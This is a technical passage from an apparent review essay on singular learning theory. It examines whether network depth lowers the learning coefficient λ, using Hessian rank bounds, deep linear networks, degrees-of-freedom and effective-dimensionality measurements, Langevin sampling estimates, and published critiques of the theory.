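If a network has 100,000 parameters and a Hessian of rank 1,000, 99% of the eigenvalues are null and λ can lie anywhere from 500 to 25,250. It is 500, or 1% of d/2, if all 99,000 flat directions are redundant, and 25,250, or just over half of d/2, if the loss rises like a fourth power in each of them. For a Bayesian learner, the expected test errors at these two values differ by a factor of 50. Many null eigenvalues are therefore compatible with a small λ but don't prove that λ is small. They do guarantee that λ is well below d/2, because a flat direction contributes at most half as much as a curved one.

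The interval narrows if some of the flat directions are known to be redundant. For networks with polynomial activations, Graziani (2026) shows in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* that one can subtract the directions due to symmetry from d before applying the upper limit. If symmetries accounted for 90,000 directions in the example, λ would be at most 2,750.

At a perfect fit, the matrix of derivatives of the function with respect to the weights has rank k. If the matrix has the same rank at all nearby weight settings, every flat direction is redundant and the local λ is exactly k/2. The network f(x) = abx meets this condition at (a, b) = (2, 3). The network f(x) = w²x fails it at w = 0, because the derivative 2wx is zero there but non-zero at every other w.

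Graziani combines this condition with the theorem of Kohn and colleagues on monomial networks. For high enough activation powers, if the true function needs every neuron, λ is exactly half the difference between the number of weights and the number of hidden neurons. This result applies to deep nonlinear networks, but not to true functions that need fewer neurons. Like the theorem, it allows no comparison across depths.

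### A fall in λ that the rank misses

The lower limit k/2 can be far below λ in networks where depth is known to help. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies deep linear networks trained by gradient descent from matched starting weights, on inputs that vary equally in all directions. In the paper's simplest case, every weight matrix passes on only the directions that the true map uses.

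For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a true map of rank 10, their theorem gives 1,900 non-zero eigenvalues after training, whatever the depth. Depth does make 100 of them L times as large as the other 1,800.

Near such a solution, the loss separates into 1,900 squares and the loss of a smaller linear network. If the hidden layers also have 100 units, the smaller network consists of L matrices of size 90 × 90, all equal to zero, with a true map of zero. The squares contribute 950 to λ. Every eigenvalue of the smaller network is null, but it contributes 3,037.5 with two matrices and 2,227.5 with ten. The totals are the values that Aoyagi's formula gave earlier for width 100 and rank 10:

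| Weight matrices (L) | Null eigenvalues | Lower limit k/2 | λ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,100 | 950 | 3,987.5 | 5,475 |
| 3 | 28,100 | 950 | 3,650 | 7,975 |
| 10 | 98,100 | 950 | 3,177.5 | 25,475 |
| 90 | 898,100 | 950 | 2,997.5 | 225,475 |

λ falls by a quarter as the number of matrices rises from two to 90, so the claim that depth reduces λ in absolute terms is true here. The Hessian's rank does not reflect this fall, because it occurs entirely in the higher-order terms of the loss. The number of null eigenvalues rises fiftyfold over the same range, which on its own would suggest a far larger effect.

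The rank can also exaggerate the difference between two solutions at the same depth. The earlier solution in which a single matrix discards all 90 unused directions has a rank of 10,000 and a local λ of 5,000. The ten-matrix solution in the table has 81% fewer non-zero eigenvalues, but its λ is only 36% lower.

### The experiments of Muta and Imaizumi

Muta and Imaizumi checked their theorem on a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, for which they could calculate λ. The true map has rank one, so the network needs only one of its hidden units. They compared three settings of the 26 weights, all of which fit perfectly:

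| Second hidden unit | Positive eigenvalues (k) | Null eigenvalues | Local λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has outgoing weights only | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Has incoming weights only | 21 | 5 | 10.5 |
| Has neither | 12 | 14 | 7 |

Setting the unit's outgoing weights to zero as well as its incoming ones produces two more null eigenvalues but leaves λ at 7. The loss then has a part of the form |a|²|b|², where a is a vector of nine numbers and b is a vector of two. These 11 directions are all flat, but together they add 1 to λ.

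They also tested nonlinear networks with three inputs, one output and a true function of zero. The networks had either one hidden layer of five or ten units, or five hidden layers of three to seven units. The value of λ isn't known for these networks, so they estimated it with the method of Lau and colleagues, which samples weights near a chosen setting and measures how much the loss rises on average. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the number of large eigenvalues was at most roughly twice the estimated λ, with some fluctuations.

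With ReLU, the results did not clearly support the inequality. Muta and Imaizumi attribute this to the fact that the theorem requires an analytic loss, which ReLU networks do not have. Four of the five settings they tested also contain units whose incoming weights are all zero, so every input falls at the corner of the ReLU. Second derivatives need not exist there, so the Hessian's rank may not be well defined. The experiment was not designed to compare the shallow and deep networks, which differed in width as well as depth.

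### When an eigenvalue counts as zero

In practice, the Hessian eigenvalues of a nonlinear network shrink gradually, with no clear cutoff between zero and nonzero. Singh and colleagues found this when they compared linear and nonlinear networks on MNIST. The tanh and ReLU networks had many tiny nonzero eigenvalues, so counting every eigenvalue above numerical precision gave a much higher rank than the linear formula. The researchers argued that these tiny eigenvalues hardly matter. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, keeping only as many eigenvectors as the linear formula predicts reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%.

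That is a good approximation to the Hessian, but it can give a very poor estimate of λ, because every positive eigenvalue adds 1/2 to λ, however small it is. Kühn and Rosenow give the example of a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs that learns the function of a random network of the same shape. When the hidden units are linear, 60 of the 460 eigenvalues are positive and 400 are exactly zero, so λ is 30. They then reduce the slope of the activation for negative inputs from 1 to 1 − ε, so the units become ReLUs at ε = 1.

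Rescaling keeps 20 eigenvalues at exactly zero. Most of the other 380 rise roughly in proportion to ε², and at ε = 1 only a small gap separates them from the large ones. The directions of these smaller eigenvalues stay almost entirely within the flat directions of the linear network. Both networks therefore have about 60 large eigenvalues and many smaller ones. But the ReLU network has 440 positive eigenvalues, and its local λ is 220, close to the d/2 of 230. λ jumps from 30 to 220 as soon as ε exceeds zero. Kühn and Rosenow found the same two groups in a network with a third weight matrix, although the directions of high curvature overlapped somewhat more with the flat directions of the linear network.

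The uncertainty is much greater in larger networks. Kühn and Rosenow also trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. After they rescaled the inputs so that 100 directions dominated, the network had about 900 directions of high curvature. If all the others were redundant, λ would be about 450. But the architecture guarantees only 384 redundant directions: 256 from rescaling the hidden neurons, and 128 because adding the same amount to all ten outputs does not change the predicted probabilities. If every other eigenvalue were positive, λ would be 205,248. (Both figures treat the end of training as an exact minimum, which it was not.)

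One possible threshold for treating an eigenvalue as zero depends on the number of examples, n. Moving a distance δ in a direction with eigenvalue h adds about nhδ²/2 to the total misfit on those examples. When δ is one, this is undetectable if h is far below 1/n. With 50,000 images, eigenvalues much smaller than 0.00002 are therefore effectively zero. The number of eigenvalues above this threshold may describe how the network behaves on that dataset better than λ does, but it is a different quantity, and it rises with n. Effective dimensionality, a related measure, weights each eigenvalue by its size instead of using a cutoff.

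Muta and Imaizumi propose using λ to interpret the eigenvalues. The Hessian's rank cannot exceed 2λ, so an estimate of λ limits how many of the largest eigenvalues one needs to treat as non-zero. This reverses the original plan of using the eigenvalues to learn about λ, and it requires an independent estimate of λ.

The number of eigenvalues below a fixed threshold also depends on how the weights are scaled, as do measures of sharpness generally. Rescaling a ReLU neuron so that its incoming weights are ten times as large divides the curvature with respect to those weights by 100. This can push eigenvalues below the threshold without changing the number of exact zeros or λ.

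## Measurements on trained networks

Two sets of experiments found lower complexity in deeper trained networks than in shallower ones with a similar number of parameters. One measured how closely a network's predictions follow its training labels, and the other measured the curvature of the loss. Neither quantity is the learning coefficient λ, and the deeper networks were also narrower. Researchers can also estimate λ itself by sampling. This method is accurate on linear networks, but its main tests on nonlinear networks do not vary depth.

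### Degrees of freedom

A flexible model follows the accidents of its training labels. To measure this, one can change a label slightly, retrain the model and see how far its prediction for that example moves. Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, define the degrees of freedom of a classifier as the sum of these sensitivities:

df = Σ ∂p(i, c)/∂y(i, c), summed over examples i and all classes c but one.

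Here y(i, c) is 1 if example i has label c and 0 otherwise, and p(i, c) is the probability the trained network gives to that class. The sum omits one class because the probabilities add up to 1. A model whose predictions don't depend on the labels has zero degrees of freedom.

To a first approximation, df is the total log loss on fresh labels for the same inputs minus the total training loss. In a regular model fitted by maximum likelihood, it equals the parameter count d, which is 2λ. No such identity holds for singular models. For a Bayesian learner, Watanabe's theory gives an expected gap between test and training loss of 2ν/n per example, where ν is the singular fluctuation, and an expected test error of λ/n. ν and λ are equal in regular models but can differ in singular ones, so a fall in df does not establish a fall in λ.

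Differentiating through a whole training run is impractical, so Gao and Jojic train the network twice. In the second run, they shift each label by 0.00001 times its own random number. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same batches, so only the labels differ. They divide each change in the predictions by 0.00001, multiply it by the random number for the corresponding label, and add up the results. The effects of one label on another example's prediction cancel on average. In logistic regression, where the right answer is the number of parameters, the method's estimate was very close.

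Gao and Jojic also trained networks with nine parameters on the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when its two binary inputs differ. Every network had four degrees of freedom, which they attribute to symmetry and implicit ties among the weights. A simpler explanation is that the task has only four distinct inputs, so a lookup table with one entry for each would also have four degrees of freedom.

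Their main experiments used sigmoid networks with one to four hidden layers of equal width. For a synthetic task, they drew 5,000 examples from a random network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 units and four outputs. They repeated the experiment on 50,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the synthetic task, the networks had roughly one degree of freedom for every 100 parameters. Wider networks had more degrees of freedom, and among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones had fewer. The same pattern appeared on the images, although adding depth brought more degrees of freedom there than on the synthetic task.

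This result resembles the fixed-budget claim, with df in place of λ, and width confounds it in the same way. On the synthetic task, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units has about 3,500 parameters, while a network with four hidden layers and the same budget has only 28 units per layer. Gao and Jojic found that df grows with width, so the narrower layers could explain much of the difference. The result doesn't show that adding layers of the same width lowers df.

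Training may also have contributed, because deep sigmoid networks are hard to train and a network that had learned little from its labels would have few degrees of freedom. Gao and Jojic pre-trained each layer to reconstruct corrupted inputs, which helps, but they also found that the degrees of freedom depend strongly on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each point in their plots comes from a single perturbed copy of the labels. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) instead averages over repeated simulations, because training is random.

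Degrees of freedom become uninformative for networks that fit their labels perfectly. If a network reproduced all its training labels, including the shifted ones, every sensitivity would be 1. With 50,000 images and ten classes, df would be 450,000 at any depth. The number of examples does not limit λ in this way, and λ can differ between two networks that fit the same labels perfectly.

Gao and Jojic added 2df to twice the total training log loss and compared the result with cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out examples. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.99 on all three datasets. With the parameter count in place of df, it was between −0.67 and −0.95. This shows that the parameter count is a poor penalty, but the score also includes the training loss, so the 0.99 correlation doesn't isolate df's contribution.

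### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality gives each Hessian eigenvalue a weight between 0 and 1 instead of counting it as zero or non-zero. If the eigenvalues of the total training loss are h₁, h₂, …, it is

N = Σ h_i/(h_i + z),

where z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue far above z adds almost 1, an eigenvalue equal to z adds 1/2, and one far below z adds almost nothing. In Bayesian terms, z is the precision of the prior on each weight, and N estimates how many directions the data have determined.

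Suppose that a network has four weights, that the average loss per example has eigenvalues 2, 0.01, 0.0001 and 0, and that z is 1. The eigenvalues of the total loss are n times as large, so N grows with the dataset:

| Examples (n) | Contributions of the four directions | N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995, 0.5, 0.01, 0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.000, 0.990, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000, 1.000, 0.990, 0 | 3.0 |

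The limit of N is 3, the rank of the Hessian. If the fourth direction is redundant, λ is 1.5, half this limit. If the loss instead rises as the fourth power of distance in that direction, λ is 1.75, but N is the same. At a minimum of the expected loss, N/2 is at most half the rank of the Hessian, and λ is at least half the rank.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, measured the effective dimensionality N of convolutional networks of many widths and depths, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Among networks with low training loss, the wide, shallow ones had higher N and higher test loss than the deeper ones. Maddox and colleagues conclude that depth gives a better compression of the data. For networks with a training loss below 0.1, test loss had a correlation of 0.93 with N and 0.98 with the logarithm of the path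 norm, a measure based only on the sizes of the weights.

These correlations pool changes in width with changes in depth, so they don't measure the effect of depth alone. The researchers also calculated only roughly the 100 largest eigenvalues, which caps N at about 100. They argue that the remaining eigenvalues contribute negligibly, but that depends on how many there are. In a network with 1.6 million parameters, if the remaining eigenvalues were each only z/1000, they would together add about 1,600 to N.

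A smaller experiment by Maddox and colleagues avoids both problems. They trained networks on 3,000 points to separate two interlocking spirals. They kept every hidden layer at 20 units, varied the number of hidden layers from one to 15, and calculated all the eigenvalues. Across 25 repetitions, the effective dimensionality N first rose with depth and then fell, as did the test loss.

The rise is hard to attribute to the global λ. The networks used ELU, which, like ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged. With suitable bias terms, an extra layer of 20 units can pass on its inputs in a form from which the next layer can recover them. The argument for inserting ReLU layers therefore applies, and the extra layer cannot raise the global λ if the shallower network can already compute the true function. Either the shallower network could not compute it, or N reflected something else, such as the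 curvature at the particular solutions that training found.

Curvature can change with depth even when neither the function nor λ changes. Take the network f(x) = w1·w2···wL·x, with equal weights and a true slope s. For inputs of unit variance, its only non-zero eigenvalue per example is L·s^(2 − 2/L). With 100 examples and z = 100, this gives:

| Layers (L) | N when the true slope is 6 | N when the true slope is 0.01 | λ in both cases |
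|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 1/2 |

Effective dimensionality rises with depth when the slope is large and falls when it is small, while the learning coefficient λ stays at 1/2. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that effective dimensionality depends on how a model is parameterised, and say they compare only models with the same parameterisation. This limitation matters most for comparisons across depths, because adding a layer changes the parameterisation.

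N can also fail to reflect a real fall in λ, because N cannot exceed the rank of the Hessian. In the linear networks of width 100 with a true map of rank 10, λ falls with depth, but the Hessian has the same rank at every depth at the solutions that Deng and colleagues describe.

Maddox and colleagues tested whether flat directions are close to redundant. They trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on two-dimensional data and moved its weights along the 500 directions of lowest curvature. A move half as long as the weight vector left every point's classification unchanged. A move about 100 times shorter along the three most curved directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes. In a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 parameters, moves along low-curvature directions left more than 99% of classifications unchanged.

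If these directions were exactly redundant, they would add nothing to λ. But the predicted probabilities can change while the classification stays the same, so the experiments cannot rule out a slow rise in the loss along them.

In *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, Sun and Nielsen (2019) define the local dimensionality of a network as the rank of its Fisher information matrix. This rank is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can alter the predicted distribution. At a perfect fit, it equals the Hessian's rank k and has the same limitations. They note that even a very small singular value adds one to the rank.

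Their description-length argument is that a network can become simpler as it gains parameters, because the degeneracy contributes negative complexity. This could be a reason to prefer large networks over small ones. But width and depth both add parameters, so the argument does not by itself favour depth.

### Estimating λ by sampling

The volume law suggests a more direct way to measure λ. Suppose we draw weights at random with probability proportional to exp(−tK), where K is the excess loss and t is large. If the multiplicity is 1, the volume of weights with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The average excess loss of the draws is then λ/t, so multiplying it by t gives λ.

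Lau and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the local learning coefficient at a trained weight setting w*:

λ̂ = nβ·[E L_n(w) − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

L_n is the average training loss, and E denotes an average over weights drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2).

The term with γ keeps the sampled weights near w*. The product nβ corresponds to t. Watanabe showed that this choice of β makes the estimate correct to leading order despite the random errors in the training loss. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so an estimate of 1,000 means that the average loss of the sampled weights is about 0.22 higher than the trained network's loss.

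The estimate therefore reflects the loss at a finite tolerance, whereas λ is defined in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero. For the earlier loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.01, λ is 1/2, but the estimate from 50,000 examples would be close to 1/4 and would approach 1/2 only with billions of examples.

For a loss that is exactly quadratic, the average has a closed form:

λ̂ = ½·Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ),

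where h_i are the eigenvalues of the average loss. This is half the effective dimensionality, with nβh_i as the eigenvalues and γ in place of z. The two measures differ only when higher-order terms matter. In the two-matrix linear network of width 100 and rank 10, the curved directions contribute at most 950 to the estimate, and the sampler has to find the other 3,037.5 in the higher-order terms.

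### The Langevin sampler

Drawing exact samples is too expensive for a large network. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

−(η/2)·[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance η,

where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples. The chain starts at w*. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise pushes them apart. Once the loss has stopped rising, its average over later steps provides the estimate.

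Deep linear networks can be used to test estimates of λ because Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value. Lau and colleagues generated several hundred of these networks, with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters and random depths, widths and ranks. The estimates were close to the theoretical values over the whole range. They remained accurate when the researchers first trained the networks by gradient descent instead of starting from a known solution.

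Comparing depths may require more precision than this test demonstrates. At width 100 and rank 10, adding a third matrix lowers λ by 8.5%, and going from ten matrices to 90 lowers it by only 5.7%. Because the test varied depth, width and rank together, it does not show whether the estimator reproduces such changes when only depth varies.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reports further checks on small ReLU networks. In one with two hidden layers of 20 units, batch-based sampling gave nearly the same estimates as a slower method that uses the full dataset and corrects its numerical errors. This validates the sampling shortcut but not the formula for λ̂, which both methods use. Furman and Lau also rescaled adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, in a way that leaves λ unchanged. The estimate did not change either, but they had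 to set the step sizes for the rescaled weights by hand.

Furman and Lau write that accuracy on nonlinear networks "remains out of reach" until theory provides exact values to compare with. Recent theorems could provide some of these values. Grillo and Montúfar's count of free directions determines the local λ of certain deep ReLU networks that use every neuron, if the inputs are varied enough.

### Step size and chain length

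Lau and colleagues identify the step size as the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread far enough in the available steps, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the loss up, and the estimate is too high or the chain diverges. To detect such errors, they calculate how often an exact version of the sampler would accept each step, and recommend an average acceptance rate between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their advice to increase the step size when acceptance is too low appears to be reversed, because larger steps cause more errors.)

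A quadratic loss shows how a short chain affects the result. After T steps, a direction with curvature h has contributed only a fraction

1 − exp(−ηT(nβh + γ))

of its final value. In the experiments that Lau and colleagues ran on ResNet18, a residual network for images, η was 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ was 1 and most chains had 3,000 steps. With these settings, a direction of curvature 0.01 should eventually add about 0.49 to the estimate, but would have added only 0.014 when the chain ended. A direction of curvature 1 would have added 94% of its final value.

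In directions of low curvature, such a short chain adds an amount to the estimate that is roughly proportional to the curvature. The estimate then partly measures sharpness, which depends on how the weights are scaled, although λ does not. Lau and colleagues warn that if the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be much too low. In a network with millions of low-curvature directions, the loss may look almost constant long before the chain reaches its final distribution.

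### Experiments on nonlinear networks

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, varying one training setting at a time and repeating each experiment with five random seeds. Learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and momentum, which carries part of each weight update into the next, from 0 to 0.9. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum produced lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, although the training loss fell to zero in most runs. Penalising large weights also lowered the estimates.

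These results link lower estimates with better generalisation in one architecture. They do not test the effect of depth, because every network had the same layers. They also do not show that the fall in λ caused the gain in accuracy, since each training setting could affect both. If higher learning rates led to solutions with less curvature, that alone would lower the estimates from chains of fixed length.

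Lau and colleagues also estimated learning coefficients of around 1,000 for ReLU networks with two hidden layers and 1.9 million parameters, trained on MNIST. That is about 0.1% of d/2. This result agrees with the general expectation that trained networks are much less complex than their parameter counts suggest, but it doesn't show that depth is responsible, because it doesn't include a comparison across depths.

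Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked such estimates against an independent measurement. They rounded the weights of Pythia language models, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters, to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ, and the fitted lines explained about 98% of the variation.

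A theorem in the same paper quantifies the connection with compression. If the true distribution is realisable, there is a code for a network's predictions and n examples whose length exceeds the ideal by λ log n, minus the usual multiplicity term, plus a bounded remainder. A network with a smaller λ therefore allows a shorter description of the data.

The link between λ and rounding is less exact. An informal volume argument suggests that rounding the weights without raising the loss by more than ε takes (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where d is the number of parameters. For a fixed ε, the bits per weight would then be proportional to λ/d and the total to λ. Redundant layers could therefore reduce the bits needed per weight without reducing the total.

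But equal volumes do not guarantee that rounding works. For example, if a loss with two weights is w1², so that it does not depend on w2, the formula gives 5 bits per weight at a tolerance of one millionth. A grid with the same spacing for both weights needs about 10 bits per weight, because w1 alone needs about 10.

Urdshals and colleagues also measure the relationship across checkpoints from the same model's training. Both quantities rise over these checkpoints, so a shared trend could account for part of the correlation. They acknowledge that their estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. They do not vary depth on its own.

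### What a comparison across depths must hold fixed

A direct test would use a true function that every network being compared can compute, such as the output of a small ReLU network with ten non-negative inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and one output. This network has 661 weights and biases, so Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound limits the global λ of any sufficiently large learner to at most 330.5. Learners with two, three, five and ten hidden layers of 100 units could train on its outputs with a fixed amount of noise added.

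Increasing depth while keeping the width at 100 would test the ratio and absolute claims. A second series, with narrower layers as depth increases, would test the fixed-budget claim. This series would also need networks that vary only in width, because a lower estimate could otherwise come from the narrower layers rather than the added depth. Every layer would have to stay wide enough for the network to compute the true function.

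Networks should reach the same loss before their estimates of λ are compared. Furman and Lau followed deep linear networks through training and found that the estimated λ rose as the loss fell, because the networks were learning maps of increasing rank. A deeper network that trained more slowly could therefore have a lower estimate only because it had learned less. Repeated runs would show how much the local λ varies between solutions at the same depth.

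Sampler settings are harder to choose. Lau and colleagues kept them fixed within each set of ResNet18 experiments so that the estimates would be comparable. But they found that linear networks of different sizes each needed their own tuning, with smaller steps and longer chains for larger models. A comparison across depths needs estimates that are comparable and settings that are tuned for each network. One solution is to keep n, β and γ the same, then reduce the step size and lengthen the chain for each network until neither change affects the estimate.

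Linear networks of the same depths could serve as a control, because Aoyagi's formula gives the decline in λ that the sampler should find at the most favourable solutions. If the sampler did not find that decline, a flat result for the nonlinear networks would be weak evidence about whether depth affects their λ.

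## From a small learning coefficient to low test error

A fall in λ with depth can only explain why deep networks overfit so little if λ governs their test error. Watanabe's theory guarantees this for a Bayesian learner with enough data. Networks trained by gradient descent don't meet all of the theory's conditions, and at realistic dataset sizes depth can have effects that λ doesn't capture and that matter more than λ.

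### How λ/n follows from λ log n

The free energy is a running total of prediction losses. Suppose a Bayesian learner has seen n examples and receives one more. The probability of all n + 1 examples is the probability of the first n, times the probability that the learner's averaged prediction gave to the new one. Taking negative logarithms,

F(n + 1) − F(n) = −log p(new example | first n examples).

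The average of the right-hand side is S, the entropy of the noise, plus the learner's expected test error. The expected free energy is about nS + λ log n, so each new example raises it by about

S + λ·[log(n + 1) − log n] ≈ S + λ/n.

Subtracting S leaves a test error of λ/n. The multiplicity m changes this by about (m − 1)/(n log n), which shrinks faster than λ/n as n grows. If λ is 100, then after 10,000 examples the next one adds about 0.01 to the free energy beyond the noise, and the next 10,000 together add about 69.

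This is only a sketch. A bounded remainder could still change by more than 1/n from one example to the next, so the law for test error needs its own proof. The argument also assumes that predictions are averaged over the posterior, that the network can compute the true function (or that a weaker condition holds instead), and that n is large enough for the volume law to apply.

### Predicting from a single setting

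A trained network makes its predictions from one weight setting. The nearest Bayesian equivalent is to draw a single setting at random from the posterior. In a comment on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet gives the expected loss of such a draw as

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the network can reach and ν is the singular fluctuation, which sets the gap between training and test loss. In a regular model, where ν equals λ, a single draw has twice the error of the Bayesian average. Aoyagi's formula gives only λ, and a fall in λ with depth lowers this error only if ν does not rise by as much.

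### True functions that the network cannot compute

If no weight setting computes the true function, λ/n describes only the error above L₀. Adding a layer may change L₀ far more than it changes λ/n, and comparing only λ would not show this.

Watanabe's results then also need a condition called relatively finite variance. One part of it requires all the best settings to make the same predictions. This fails, for example, if the true value is 0 and the model can output only −1 or 1, which are equally good but different. The other part requires the average log-likelihood ratio between the best setting and any other to be at least a fixed multiple of the ratio's average square. Realisable functions satisfy both parts automatically. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

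Small mismatches can also change λ itself. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an online post, points out that a slight change to the loss usually removes exact degeneracy. Its example is a two-layer linear network that has to reproduce a weight matrix from a real model. The strength of such a matrix's i-th strongest direction is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the hundredth direction still has 16% of the strength of the first. No clear gap separates the directions that matter from those that don't, and treating the weaker ones as zero gives the wrong free energy at every dataset size.

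The best evidence for the absolute claim comes from deep linear networks, where λ falls with depth only if the rank of the true map is at least two below the width. A map whose strengths follow a power law has full rank, so its λ is the same at every depth.

### Datasets too small for the limit

The theory keeps d fixed and lets n grow. In practice n is often smaller than d. The CIFAR-10 network, for example, had 410,880 weights and 50,000 training images. This alone does not invalidate the theory, because λ may be far below d/2. Whether the theory applies at a given n depends mainly on whether the volume of good settings already shrinks with exponent λ at a tolerance of about 1/n, which is roughly the smallest loss detectable from n examples.

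Depth can delay this. Take the network that multiplies its input by L weights, each between −1 and 1, when the true function is zero. Its λ is 1/2 at every depth. The exponent that applies at a particular tolerance is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at that point, and it can be much lower:

| Layers (L) | Exponent at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Exponent at ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
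| 2 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1/2 |

A Bayesian learner's test error is approximately the exponent at ε = 1/n, divided by n. With 10,000 examples, depth therefore lowers the error a great deal here, even though it does not change λ. The benefit shrinks as the dataset grows and disappears in the limit.

In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob describes a similar problem in a nonlinear network. The network has one input, one output and 128 tanh units without biases, and so 256 weights. The true function is again zero, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. Vaintrob gives λ as 64. This is the local value where the outgoing weights are all zero and the incoming weights all differ in size, because the loss there curves in 128 directions. The global λ is much lower, since small incoming weights make the units resemble one another.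 It is about 5.7 by the same calculation that gives 50 for 10,000 hidden units.

The critique doesn't depend on the value of 64, though its most dramatic figures do. Vaintrob splits the network's output into Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for normally distributed inputs. Their coefficients shrink so quickly with degree that n examples are enough to detect only the first few, and the number detectable grows roughly as (log n)². In a sampling experiment, the estimate of λ grew in the same way instead of staying constant. If that pattern held, going from 1,000 examples to a million would quadruple the estimate.

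Vaintrob concludes that the estimate would reach 64 only with an astronomically large dataset, and that until then the network learns the zero function more easily than λ = 64 implies. The increase in free energy per example still equals the test error, so an estimate made at a given n is still informative about the error at that n. But the estimate depends on both the network and the dataset, and it may not rank two depths in the same order as λ does.

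Vaintrob expects depth to cause a further problem, because later layers can suppress small errors from earlier ones. A parameter setting far from any exact degeneracy can then have a loss so low that no realistic dataset would distinguish it from a truly degenerate one.

### Why the favoured functions should be the right ones

Skalse accepts the mathematics but denies that it explains generalisation. A large network can fit a small training set with many functions, most of which predict new data badly. An explanation must show why training finds one that predicts well. Skalse calls the λ/n law "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior over functions that the network implies. The law holds for every function the network can compute, but only once n is large. With little data, how well the network predicts depends on whether the prior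 suits the task.

Depth changes that prior, and the network with one weight per layer shows how this can hurt. If the true slope is 0.5 instead of zero, λ is 1/2 at every depth. But ten layers give slopes near 0.5 only about a ten-millionth of the prior density that one layer gives them. This raises the ten-layer learner's test error, added up over all the examples, by about 16. The ten-layer prior favours slopes near zero, which helped in the table above but hurts here, and λ reflects neither effect.

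Skalse's own example is a model that computes polynomials of degree four:

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Skalse argues that this model has a lower λ for complex curves such as x⁴ than for simple ones, and would therefore generalise badly. Murfet questioned the calculation in the comments, and it seems to be wrong. With varied inputs, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. The multiplicity is 9 for x² and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the simpler curve.

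The general objection still holds, because Lau and colleagues construct a model where it is correct. In their one-weight model w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), let f₁ be a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ a complex one, such as a random lookup table. As calculated earlier, λ is 1/2 for f₁ and 1/16 for f₂, so the complex function has the smaller λ. Suppose w is uniform between 0 and 1, and the average squared difference between the two functions is 1. Then the model matches the lookup table to within a loss of one millionth for 42% of the values of w, and matches the identity equally well for only about 0.01%.

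They offer the example in a reply to Skalse. Their λ measures how much information it takes to specify a function within a particular model, not how complex the function is in itself. They agree that a bias towards low λ alone would be a circular explanation of why networks learn simple functions. But they find their own example contrived, because the weight w only blends two ready-made functions, whereas the weights of a neural network act more like the source code of a program. They therefore think a low λ may go with simplicity in a more general sense for neural networks, and leave this to future work.

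Skalse also thinks that the two probably go together in neural networks. The disagreement is about whether singular learning theory explains why. In the comments, Murfet separates two questions: how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all, and why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Murfet thinks the theory is close to answering the first. For the second, it shows only that networks must have low values of L₀, λ and ν on such data. Murfet thinks the few results specific to neural networks are far from an answer, including the result that λ stays bounded in deep linear networks however many layers they have. Skalse agreed with this description of the dispute.

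### A bound near a global minimum

Muta and Imaizumi also proved a bound on test loss that does not require Bayesian averaging. Let w₀ be a weight setting with the lowest possible expected loss. For some distance δ, every setting within δ of w₀ satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 96·√(2λAB/n) + Cδ² + η,

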